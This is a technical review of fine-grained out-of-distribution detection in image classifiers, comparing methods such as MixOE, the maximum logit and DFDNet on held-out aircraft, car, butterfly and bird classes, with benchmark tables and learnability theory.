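To isolate the effect of similarity, an experiment has to keep the classifier and the known test images the same and change only the unknown images. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, a later version of their mixup paper, with four datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on most of the classes, then tested it separately with the remaining classes as close unknowns and with images from the other three datasets as distant unknowns.

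### Missing species and misplaced cars

The bird images came from North American Birds, which has more species than CUB-200. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each dataset into known and held-out classes three times.

| Dataset | Known classes | Held-out classes | Known test images | Held-out test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | about 3,000 | about 330 |
| Cars | 150 | 46 | about 6,200 | 1,831 to 1,910 |
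| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | 11,019 to 11,513 | 3,458 to 3,952 |
| Birds | 200 | 55 | about 8,500 | 2,149 to 2,250 |

(The paper's own summary gives 12 held-out aircraft classes, but the lists in its appendix have ten.)

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods on a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet: the MSP, ODIN, the energy score, three versions of outlier exposure, and Rotation, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been turned. Mahalanobis distance produced only a numerical error.

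For outlier exposure they used WebVision, a collection of web photographs found by searching for ImageNet's category names. They first removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, so the auxiliary images provided no information about either set of unknown classes.

The table shows TNR95, the percentage of unknown images that a detector rejects when it accepts 95% of the known ones. It equals 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better. The figures are averages over the three splits, calculated from the results in the paper's appendix. The last column shows results for the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

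| Dataset | Unknowns | MSP | Energy | Outlier exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | distant | 71.2 | 83.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Aircraft | held-out | 21.4 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 |
| Cars | distant | 87.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Cars | held-out | 56.1 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| Butterflies | distant | 88.5 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Butterflies | held-out | 32.8 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Birds | distant | 68.7 | 77.1 | 98.0 | 91.9 |
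| Birds | held-out | 22.4 | 19.2 | 21.4 | 26.7 |

Most of the existing methods rejected around 80% or more of the distant unknowns. On the split that the paper plots, none of them rejected more than about 30% of the held-out aircraft, butterflies or birds, though they rejected 30 to 39% on the other two butterfly splits. The drop looks milder when measured by AUROC. For the MSP on birds, AUROC fell from 93% to 77%, even though the detector accepts nearly four in five unknown birds at the usual threshold.

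Outlier exposure greatly improved detection of the distant unknowns, raising the rejection rate on birds from 69% to 98%. On the held-out classes, it did slightly worse than the plain MSP on all four datasets.

The ranking of detectors also changed. On all four datasets, the energy score beat the MSP on distant unknowns but lost to it on held-out classes. Across all seven existing methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.25 on aircraft, −0.36 on butterflies, −0.61 on cars and −0.79 on birds. Only the correlation for birds is significant, and only barely. The seven methods are not independent, since three are versions of outlier exposure, and several methods score within a point or two of each other on the held-out classes. But both tests use the same classifier architecture, known classes and test images of those classes, unlike the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and larger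 datasets. At the very least, a detector's success on distant unknowns was not a reason to choose it for close ones.

Some of the drop may be due to the loss of covariate shift, because the held-out classes come from the same collection as the known ones and the distant unknowns do not. The weakness of held-out classes is that there are often very few of them. With ten held-out aircraft variants, the MSP rejected 29.9% of the unknown images on one split and 15.9% and 18.5% on the other two. That spread is larger than the average gain from any method in the table. Comparing methods on the same split avoids much of the problem, but results from a single split are weak evidence of how well a detector would do on another ten variants.

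### Mixing known images with outliers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the network's feature space. They froze a classifier trained only on known images and added a layer that compresses its 2,048 features into two. They trained this layer only on the known classes, so that the unknown images had no influence on the resulting map. They then placed all the other images on that map.

The distant unknowns occupied a fairly compact region, mostly away from the clusters of known classes. The auxiliary images used for outlier exposure surrounded that region, although they showed none of the same objects. This would explain how training on pictures of furniture, for example, can make a bird classifier assign low confidence to cars. The held-out birds were spread much more widely, and many lay next to or inside the clusters of known species, where few auxiliary images fell.

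A two-dimensional map can make images look close together when they are far apart in the other 2,046 dimensions, so this is more an illustration than a proof. It agrees with the detection results, though, and it suggested a remedy.

Mixture outlier exposure, or MixOE, creates training images between the known ones and the outliers. It combines a known image $x_{\text{in}}$ with an auxiliary image $x_{\text{out}}$, either by averaging their pixels or by pasting a piece of one into the other. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the known image in the mixture. (It has nothing to do with the detection threshold.) The label is a mixture as well:

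$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $\mathcal{U}$ spreads it evenly over all known classes.

Suppose a classifier knows 200 bird species and a mixed image is 60% song sparrow and 40% armchair. The target probability for song sparrow is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{200} = 0.602$$

and each of the other 199 species gets $0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{200} = 0.002$. These add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the target is the ordinary label, and with $\lambda = 0$ every species gets 0.005, which is the target in plain outlier exposure. The classifier therefore learns to lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the known classes.

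Zhang and colleagues drew $\lambda$ at random during training and fine-tuned the finished classifier for ten epochs, using at most 70,000 auxiliary images. They then used the MSP as the detector.

The cut-and-paste version, shown in the table, rejected 4 to 13 percentage points more of the held-out images than the MSP did without it. It also raised ordinary classification accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. But on birds the rejection rate rose only from 22.4% to 26.7%, and MixOE was worse than plain outlier exposure at rejecting distant unknowns.

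Some of MixOE's gain doesn't require outliers. When Zhang and colleagues cut and pasted between pairs of known images, the rejection of held-out cars rose by 9.1 points, compared with 12.8 for MixOE. On the other datasets, this method produced about a third to a half of MixOE's gain. But mixing known images made distant unknowns harder to detect. A mixture of two known classes always has a target of at least 50% for one of them, so the classifier is never trained to assign equal probability to every class.

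Adding plain outlier exposure to this training lowered accuracy by up to 10% and the rejection of held-out classes by up to 20%, compared with the ordinary classifier. Some auxiliary images lie close to the mixtures of known images in feature space, and the combined objective assigns the two very different targets.

### Unknowns graded by difficulty

MixOE's tests have only two levels of similarity, and the distant level involves a change of dataset. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built a more gradual test, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which even the easy unknowns of a bird classifier are birds. (OpenOOD's SSB-hard set comes from its ImageNet part.)

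For birds they used CUB-200, whose images carry labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species $i$ has a list $m_i$ of how often each attribute appears in its pictures. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$s(i,j) = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i \rVert\, \lVert m_j \rVert}$$

The more similar an unknown species is to the closest known species, the harder it is to detect. For example, a known species might have frequencies of (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) for three attributes. An unknown species with frequencies of (0.8, 0.2, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.99 to it and would be hard to detect. One with frequencies of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.30 and would be easy to detect, provided no other known species is more similar to it.

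Vaze and colleagues tried a million random choices of the 100 known species and kept the one that made the unknowns most difficult. The bird test is therefore harder than a test with randomly chosen unknown species would be.

The aircraft labels form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant. If the classifier was trained on the Airbus A330-200, the A330-300 is a hard unknown because it belongs to the same family. A variant from another Airbus family is of medium difficulty, and one from a manufacturer not in the training data is easy. For cars, Vaze and colleagues compared the class names. Hard unknowns share a make, model and body type with a known car but come from another year, or share only the make and model. Easy ones share just the make. They say cars gave them the most trouble because cars with similar names don't always look similar.

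| Dataset | Known classes (test images) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| Stanford Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | merged with hard | 22 (923) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | none | 1,000 (50,000) |

For ImageNet, they added up the steps from each unknown class to all 1,000 known classes in the category tree behind the dataset. Unlike in the bird test, an unknown class that closely resembles one known class can still count as easy if it is far from most of the others.

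With the maximum logit as the detector, AUROC fell from 88.3% on easy unknown bird classes to 79.3% on the medium and hard ones combined. On aircraft it fell from 90.7% to 82.3%, and on ImageNet from 78.7% to 72.8%. For cars, a related measure that also requires known images to be classified correctly fell from 92.2% to 81.1%.

For birds, average precision fell from 67% to 58% to 47% across the three separate levels of similarity. Average precision reflects how many of the images flagged as unknown really are unknown. It normally falls when unknowns become rarer, but they make up about a quarter of the images at each level, so the decline comes from the greater similarity.

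The number of unknown classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known classes. On ImageNet, increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced AUROC by only about 0.6 points, a tenth of the difference between the easy and hard sets. Open-set researchers had previously measured a test's difficulty by its "openness", which depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes.

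Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, used the same hierarchy to vary how similar held-out aircraft were to the known classes, and found that detection declined less evenly. The MSP had an AUROC of 89% for held-out manufacturers and 88% for held-out families, but only 75% for held-out variants of a known family.

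Their own method, TernaryMixOE, adds mixtures of two known images to MixOE's training, on the theory that a new variant often looks like something between two known ones. On missing variants, it raised AUROC from MixOE's 79.3% to 80.8% and cut FPR95 from 59% to 50%. It was worse than MixOE on missing manufacturers and families, so a test that pooled all the unknowns would have hidden the improvement. On satellite images of ships, plain outlier exposure beat both mixing methods at both levels tested, which suggests that its failure on birds and aircraft isn't universal.

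Pretraining complicates all of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, as did Fleischmann and colleagues, so their networks may already have seen some of the "unknown" classes. To avoid this overlap, Vaze and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 without labels on photographs of places. If earlier exposure makes unknown birds easier to recognise as unknown, the poor results from ImageNet-pretrained networks would probably have been even worse without it.

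### Do more accurate classifiers detect unknowns better?

Very little of what was learned on small benchmarks has so far carried over to unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones. The best candidate for an exception is the positive correlation Vaze and colleagues found between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones. One might have expected the opposite, since a network that fits its known classes very closely could be worse at detecting anything else.

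They first trained a small convolutional network in three ways on the usual open-set benchmarks, including held-out-class splits of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. That number probably overstates the effect of accuracy, because it covers several datasets. Accuracy and AUROC are both higher on MNIST than on Tiny ImageNet, which would produce a high correlation even if improving a classifier on a given dataset did not improve detection.

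A second experiment avoids this problem by staying on Tiny ImageNet and improving the training step by step. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 69.6% to 83.0%. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93 across the steps, including a final one that combined several networks.

The steps did not all raise accuracy and AUROC in the same proportion. Longer training with a better learning-rate schedule added 13 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, added less than 2 points of accuracy and almost 5 of AUROC. Accuracy is a useful guide to detection performance, but some changes in training clearly help detection for reasons other than higher accuracy.

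The relationship also appeared on ImageNet. Across very different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard unknowns and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included the supposedly unknown categories.

Much of the apparent progress in detection on small benchmarks may have come from better classifiers. The published AUROC of the MSP on Tiny ImageNet was 57.7%, from networks trained for only 30 epochs. With better training and the maximum logit, Vaze and colleagues reached 83.0%, above more elaborate methods that had been reported to improve greatly on the baseline. When they applied the same training improvements to a leading earlier method, its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

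They offer two explanations, the first of which is calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better warning. But calibration only concerns images from the known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on 100 bird species and still classify images of another species with full confidence.

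The other explanation is based on how the features changed during training on CIFAR-10. The feature vectors of known images grew much longer than those of unknown images, but the vectors of difficult known images also stayed shorter. If the network represents unknown images like difficult known ones, longer training will further separate known from unknown images. The maximum logit preserves differences in vector length that the softmax largely removes.

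The correlation can't predict how difficult a particular set of unknowns will be. On the three aircraft splits of Zhang and colleagues, the classifiers had almost the same accuracy (89.5%, 89.4% and 89.9%), but the MSP's AUROC on the held-out variants was 85.9%, 78.7% and 77.6%. And on any one split, the same classifier, with the same accuracy, was good at rejecting cars but bad at rejecting unknown birds.

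Accuracy doesn't reliably show which of two methods detects unknowns better, either. On the hard CUB-200 unknowns, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 79.3%, and ARPL+, a method that learns points representing what each class is not, had 75.5%. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 86.2% and 85.9%. Outlier exposure shows a larger mismatch on distant unknowns. It raised the rejection rate on aircraft by 28 points while accuracy fell slightly.

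Fine-grained data still offers some support for the correlation, since MixOE improved both accuracy and the detection of held-out classes on all four datasets. But Vaze and colleagues did not vary accuracy much in their own fine-grained experiments, so the strongest evidence comes from small images and ImageNet. Someone building a bird detector can reasonably follow the advice to train the classifier well first, but they can't use the correlation to choose which score to use with it or to judge whether the result is good enough.

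### Results in 2026

Researchers still use both sets of splits. In *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, Li, Huang and Guan (2026) report results on the MixOE splits for their own network, DFDNet, and for several detectors published after MixOE. The table gives each method's average TNR95 on held-out classes, in order of publication.

| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
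|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (2016) | 21.4 | 56.1 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| MixOE (2021) | 29.5 | 68.9 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| ViM (2022) | 7.3 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 8.9 |
| SCALE (2024) | 12.0 | 40.3 | 33.0 | 15.7 |
| PRO with MSP (2025) | 15.8 | 41.8 | 26.5 | 16.5 |
| DFDNet with MixOE (2026) | 30.6 | 70.3 | 41.5 | 30.8 |

The three post-hoc detectors from 2022 to 2025 are almost all worse than the MSP, the oldest method in the table. The clearest example is ViM, which adds an extra logit based on the part of an image's features that the training images rarely use. On aircraft, it rejected 100% of the distant unknowns but only 7.3% of the held-out variants, probably because a new variant uses much the same features as the known ones and leaves ViM little to measure.

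DFDNet is designed to make the classifier ignore everything except the object. One part of the network reduces information about style, such as colour and lighting. Another learns to reconstruct the image, with a reward for reproducing the region that identifies the class and a penalty for reproducing the background. On its own, with the MSP as its score, DFDNet improved the rejection of held-out aircraft and birds by about 3 points but worsened that of cars and butterflies by about 2. Combined with MixOE, it had the best results on all four datasets, though it was only 1 to 4 points ahead of MixOE alone.

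Li and colleagues say their backbone is a ResNet but don't give its depth or pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for MixOE. The two papers' figures for the MSP and MixOE match, but Li and colleagues report 44.5% for ODIN on held-out cars, where the original results average 50.5%, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

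If the results are taken at face value, the best combination catches about a third of the held-out cars that the MSP missed, and 11 to 13% of the missed aircraft, butterflies and birds. The difference between distant and close unknowns grew on two of the datasets. On birds, the MSP rejected 69% of the distant unknowns and 22% of the held-out species, a difference of 46 points. DFDNet with MixOE rejects 95% and 31%, which widens the difference to 64 points.

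*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) follows up the benefits of label smoothing by adjusting the amount for each training image. An image that lies clearly within its own class gets strong smoothing, while one close to a competing class gets little, so that training pulls it harder towards its own class. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, adding this to four existing training methods generally improved results, by up to 4.7% in AUROC, accuracy or the measure that combines them. The largest gain is only about half the difference in AUROC that Vaze and colleagues found between easy and hard birds.

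*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, CVPR 2026) uses no auxiliary images. The method computes how each pixel affects the logit of the correct class and adds a multiple of those values to the image. This damages the parts that identify the object while making the classifier more confident. The classifier is then trained to make low-confidence predictions on the altered images. On held-out aircraft, Regmi reports an AUROC about 3 points above the nearest rivals. One of them, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, scored 86.8%, so the new method reached roughly 90%, compared with 80.5% for the MSP.

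These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, even though Regmi also used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Regmi's MSP baseline rejected 36% of the unknown aircraft, against 21% in the MixOE study. MixOE, with scene photographs as its auxiliary images, helped on cars but not on aircraft. The energy score rejected 49% of the unknown aircraft and clearly beat the MSP, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it slightly worse. The ranking of methods can therefore change between two tests on held-out aircraft, even with the same type of network and pretraining.

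## Theory: why similar classes defeat the usual scores

Whether two class averages are close depends on how much the images within each class vary. Low inter-class variance, meaning that the class averages lie close together, is therefore not enough on its own to explain the poor results on held-out species and aircraft variants.

Suppose a classifier used only one feature, the length of a sparrow's bill. One known species averages 10 mm and another 12 mm. Bill length separates the two species almost perfectly if individual birds typically deviate from their species' average by 0.2 mm, but poorly if they typically deviate by 2 mm, even though neither species' average has changed.

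The general version of this comparison uses two quantities. For $n$ images with feature vectors $z_i$, of which $n_c$ belong to class $c$,

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i \in c} \lVert z_i - \mu_c \rVert^2, \qquad B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2$$

The within-class scatter $W$ is the average squared distance between an image and the average $\mu_c$ of its own class. The between-class scatter $B$ is the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average $\mu$. With equal numbers of both sparrows, $B$ is 1 mm² however much the birds vary within each species, because each species' average lies 1 mm from the overall average of 11 mm. $W$ is 0.04 mm² if the birds vary little, which gives a ratio $B/W$ of 25, and 4 mm² if they vary a lot, which gives 0.25.

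An unknown species with an average bill of 11 mm would lie 1 mm from both known species. That is five standard deviations if bills vary little within a species and half a standard deviation if they vary a lot.

The scatter ratio describes only the known classes. A low ratio among bird species doesn't make a chair hard to detect, which is why several detectors rejected nearly all the unknown images on CUB-200 in the portability audit. The ratio is more informative about held-out species, because these are probably about as close to the known species as the known species are to each other. Even then, it may overstate how well the held-out species are separated from the known ones, because training pulls the images of each known class together and pushes the known classes apart, but does neither for classes missing from the training data.

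### From separation to AUROC and FPR95

A simple model shows how separation affects the two metrics. Suppose a hypothetical detector measures how unfamiliar an image looks, so a high value here means "unknown". Its values for known images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its values for unknown images follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$.

AUROC is then the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher value than a random known one. The difference between their values has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$. To accept 95% of known images, the threshold has to be 1.645, and FPR95 is the share of unknown images below it. Therefore

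$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than $x$.

| Separation $d$ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |

Reducing $d$ from 4 to 3 lowers AUROC by only 1.5 points, although the detector accepts about ten times as many unknown images. On an easy benchmark, AUROC can therefore make quite different detectors look equally good.

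The model roughly fits the MSP's results on birds in the MixOE experiments. The MSP's AUROC of 93% on distant unknowns corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.1, which predicts an FPR95 of 33%, compared with a measured 31%. Its AUROC of 77% on held-out species corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.05, which predicts an FPR95 of 73%, compared with a measured 78%. Replacing distant unknowns with held-out species cut the separation by about half.

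### Softmax confidence among look-alike classes

The model doesn't explain why one score separates known from unknown images better than another. For the MSP, part of the explanation is that similar known classes split the probability between them, which is the reason Hendrycks and colleagues gave for preferring the maximum logit. If $m$ classes fit an image equally well, its MSP can't exceed $1/m$. A photograph that fits four sparrow species equally well gets at most 0.25, however strongly it resembles all four.

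The table compares four invented images, for a classifier with two sparrow species and one other class.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sparrow that fits both species | (8, 8, 0) | 0.50 | 8 |
| Known sparrow that clearly fits one species | (7, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 7 |
| Unknown chair | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3 |
| Unknown sparrow midway between the two species | (8, 8, 0) | 0.50 | 8 |

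As in the earlier sparrow example, the MSP ranks the chair above the ambiguous known sparrow, and the maximum logit doesn't.

Photographs with several objects are an extreme case of the same problem, since a picture of a dog beside a bicycle belongs to two classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on such photographs from the COCO dataset, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. The unknown images came from 20 other categories, taken from ImageNet. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90.3%. Applying a softmax to the same logits to compute the MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6%.

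But the maximum logit gives the unknown sparrow a higher score than the clear known one, while the MSP ranks these two correctly. An unknown species that falls between two known species divides the probability between them, as an ambiguous known bird does, and here the low confidence helps to detect the unknown. This may partly explain why the energy score, which closely follows the maximum logit in an ordinary classifier, did worse than the MSP on all four sets of held-out classes in the MixOE experiments.

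The unknown sparrow also has exactly the same logits as the ambiguous known one, so no score computed from the logits can separate them. Hendrycks and colleagues' own results on unfamiliar kinds of scenes suggest that a better formula helps little against close unknowns. At the usual threshold, the maximum logit accepted 89% of the unfamiliar images as known, and the MSP accepted 88%.

### Level and sharpness

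De la Jara and colleagues explain the changing detector rankings in their audit with two properties of an image's logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$. The level is the largest logit, $\max_c \ell_c$, which measures how well the image matches its best class in absolute terms. The sharpness is the largest logit minus the mean logit, $\max_c \ell_c - \bar{\ell}$, which measures how much the best class stands out.

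They prove that MCM, the high-temperature version of the MSP for vision-language models, discards the level. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. When the temperature $T$ is much larger than the range of the logits, the approximation $e^x \approx 1 + x$ also gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \bar{\ell}\right)$$

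Only the bracketed term on the right varies, so MCM ranks images almost exactly by sharpness. In the main benchmarks, replacing MCM with sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points.

Level and sharpness do not determine each other. Logits of (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.20) both have a sharpness of 0.10, but their levels are 0.30 and 0.40. Logits of (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.30, 0.30) have the same level, but the second set has a sharpness of zero. Calculating one quantity from the other requires the average logit, which varies between images.

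De la Jara and colleagues class both the MSP and MCM as detectors that keep only sharpness. Sharpness as they define it correctly ranks the ambiguous known sparrow (2.67) above the chair (2.00), so a lack of sharpness doesn't explain the MSP's trouble with look-alike classes. At an ordinary temperature, the softmax depends mostly on the gap between the best class and the classes that score closest to it. At a high temperature, it depends on the gap between the best class and the average of all classes, which a single similar species among 200 barely changes. This would explain why MCM was so much better than the MSP on birds in the audit.

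Temperature also matters for the energy score. CLIP's raw logits are cosines, which lie close together, and for such logits

$$\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c} \approx \log K + \bar{\ell} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}{2}$$

The energy score therefore mostly tracks how well an image matches the known classes on average. In a classifier with logits such as 8 and 0, it mostly tracks the largest logit instead. The same formula can behave differently on two networks, which is one reason to expect detector rankings to change with the model.

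To test whether level was what MCM lacked, De la Jara and colleagues combined MCM with other quantities and accepted an image only if it looked typical on each of them. MCM alone had an average FPR95 of 42.6% over five tasks. Adding level lowered it to 32.0%, adding sharpness to 37.5%, and adding both to 30.5%. Entropy and the variance of the logits each raised it to 47.2%, and random noise raised it to 54.1%. The improvement therefore depends on which information is added, since a stricter rule doesn't help by itself. The gain from sharpness is a little surprising because MCM already measures it, but their version also measured how much one region of the image stood out from the rest.

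The decomposition explains why detectors can disagree about distant unknowns when the known classes are similar. On CUB-200, level alone separated the birds from the unrelated unknowns almost perfectly, but MCM discards level. An unknown sparrow, however, could match one sparrow name both strongly and distinctly, and would then look normal on both measures. The audit did not test this because it included no held-out bird species.

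### Do classifiers keep the features that detection needs?

All of these scores depend on what the classifier has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the group that built DFDNet) argue that this is the real problem. A classifier needs only the features that separate its known classes, and these may not include the features that would reveal a new class.

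In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy on them, and dogs served as the unknown class. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

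Confidence scores also measure uncertainty about the label, which is different from novelty. Some known images fit several labels. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on the logits could barely separate ImageNet images that human annotators had given more than one label from images of unknown categories, with an AUROC of about 60%. Unknown images can also produce confident predictions. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it classified real trucks, and ImageNet classifiers were so confident about pictures of striped textures that detection was close to chance.

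Better estimates of uncertainty don't necessarily solve this. Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters, which shrinks as the training data grow. It would disappear with unlimited pictures of known classes, even though unknown classes would still exist. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training images.

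It is harder to say how much of the necessary information the features have lost and how much the detectors fail to use. To find out, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both known and unknown images, then tested it on new images from the same datasets. No real detector could be trained this way. The oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet's known classes from the unknown categories of ImageNet-OOD, a set chosen to have no overlap in meaning with the known ones. Its AUROC was below 95% even with the largest network they tried, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

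The oracle is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling its remaining error irreducible for any method based on features. But the best of six common detectors consistently did worse than the oracle, so much of that detector's error came from failing to use information that the features still contained.

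Irrelevant features seem to explain a large part of that gap. Li and colleagues used both known and unknown images to find the number of principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) that worked best with Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only those components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best number depended on the unknown images. For one transformer, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's species.

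Irrelevant features can make a detector much worse. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown images differ from known ones by four standard deviations in one of them. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 99.8%. A detector that adds up the squared deviations in all 512 has an AUROC of about 64%, because random variation in the other 511 hides most of the difference. If it used only 32 features, including the one that differs, its AUROC would be about 88%.

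A detector also can't learn which features matter by modeling the known images more accurately. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, known values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and unknown values with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the known distribution exactly and treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar has an AUROC of 86%. Treating only high values as unfamiliar raises this to 92%, but choosing the correct side requires knowing something about the unknowns.

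Examples of unknown classes could supply that knowledge, but they have to resemble the unknown classes that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure failed similarly on held-out species.

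### How damaging is this objection?

Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknowns, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. They rightly call this poor, but the MSP still rejected about a third of the unknown images at a threshold where guessing would reject 5%. Even the held-out birds in the MixOE experiments were far from indistinguishable, with an AUROC of 77%.

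Their starkest examples also involve classifiers with only two or three known classes. To separate 200 bird species, a network has to learn features such as bills, wing bars and breast markings, many of which should also help to distinguish a 201st species. A bird classifier may therefore be much better at detecting a new species than a classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks is at detecting a dog. Li and colleagues themselves found that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to be better detectors, although this relationship was less reliable above about 75% accuracy.

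This argument responds to the claim that the whole approach is misconceived, but a new species may still differ from a known one only in something the classifier has learned to ignore. For example, if the known species all have different songs and plumage, the network may have learned to classify them without using leg colour, and so could miss a new species that differs from its nearest relative only in the colour of its legs.

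### When can a detector be learned at all?

The most general results concern any learning method, not just the usual scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending their conference paper of 2022, consider a learner that sees only known images and must later deal with a mixture of known and unknown ones. Detection is learnable, in their sense, if some learning method $A$ satisfies

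$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ known images, $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of a classifier $h$ on the mixture, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. Given enough training images, the learner must get as close as we like to the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every permitted pair $D$ of known and unknown distributions.

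If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases such as a set of classifiers that all accept and reject the same images. The obstacle is overlap between known and unknown images. Suppose 10% of known images and 50% of unknown images fall in the same region of the feature space. If 1% of incoming images are unknown, accepting everything in that region causes errors on 0.5% of all images, while rejecting everything causes errors on 9.9%. If half of incoming images are unknown, accepting causes errors on 25% and rejecting on 5%. The best decision therefore depends on how common unknown images are, which can't be learned from the training data.

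Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the unknowns are. The difficulty with AUROC is that different unknown classes can overlap with different parts of the known data, and each may require a different ranking of the images.

A post-hoc detector works with features, and two clearly different photographs can have almost the same features, as the cats and dogs did. The feature distributions of two species can therefore overlap even if their photographs are never identical.

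Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of classifiers has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), includes one that accepts infinitely many possible inputs, and can flag any given input as unknown. For fully connected networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result to classifiers of any capacity. Detection remains unlearnable even under a looser definition that lets the number of training images needed depend on the known distribution. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and if unknown images can lie arbitrarily close to known ones, the learner can't determine which gaps belong to the known classes.

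Their positive results require stronger assumptions. The table summarises the main cases from both papers.

| Assumption about known and unknown data | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They may overlap in any way | No |
| They don't overlap, but may come arbitrarily close | Not in general |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly to a fixed degree | Yes |
| They are always more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart | Yes |

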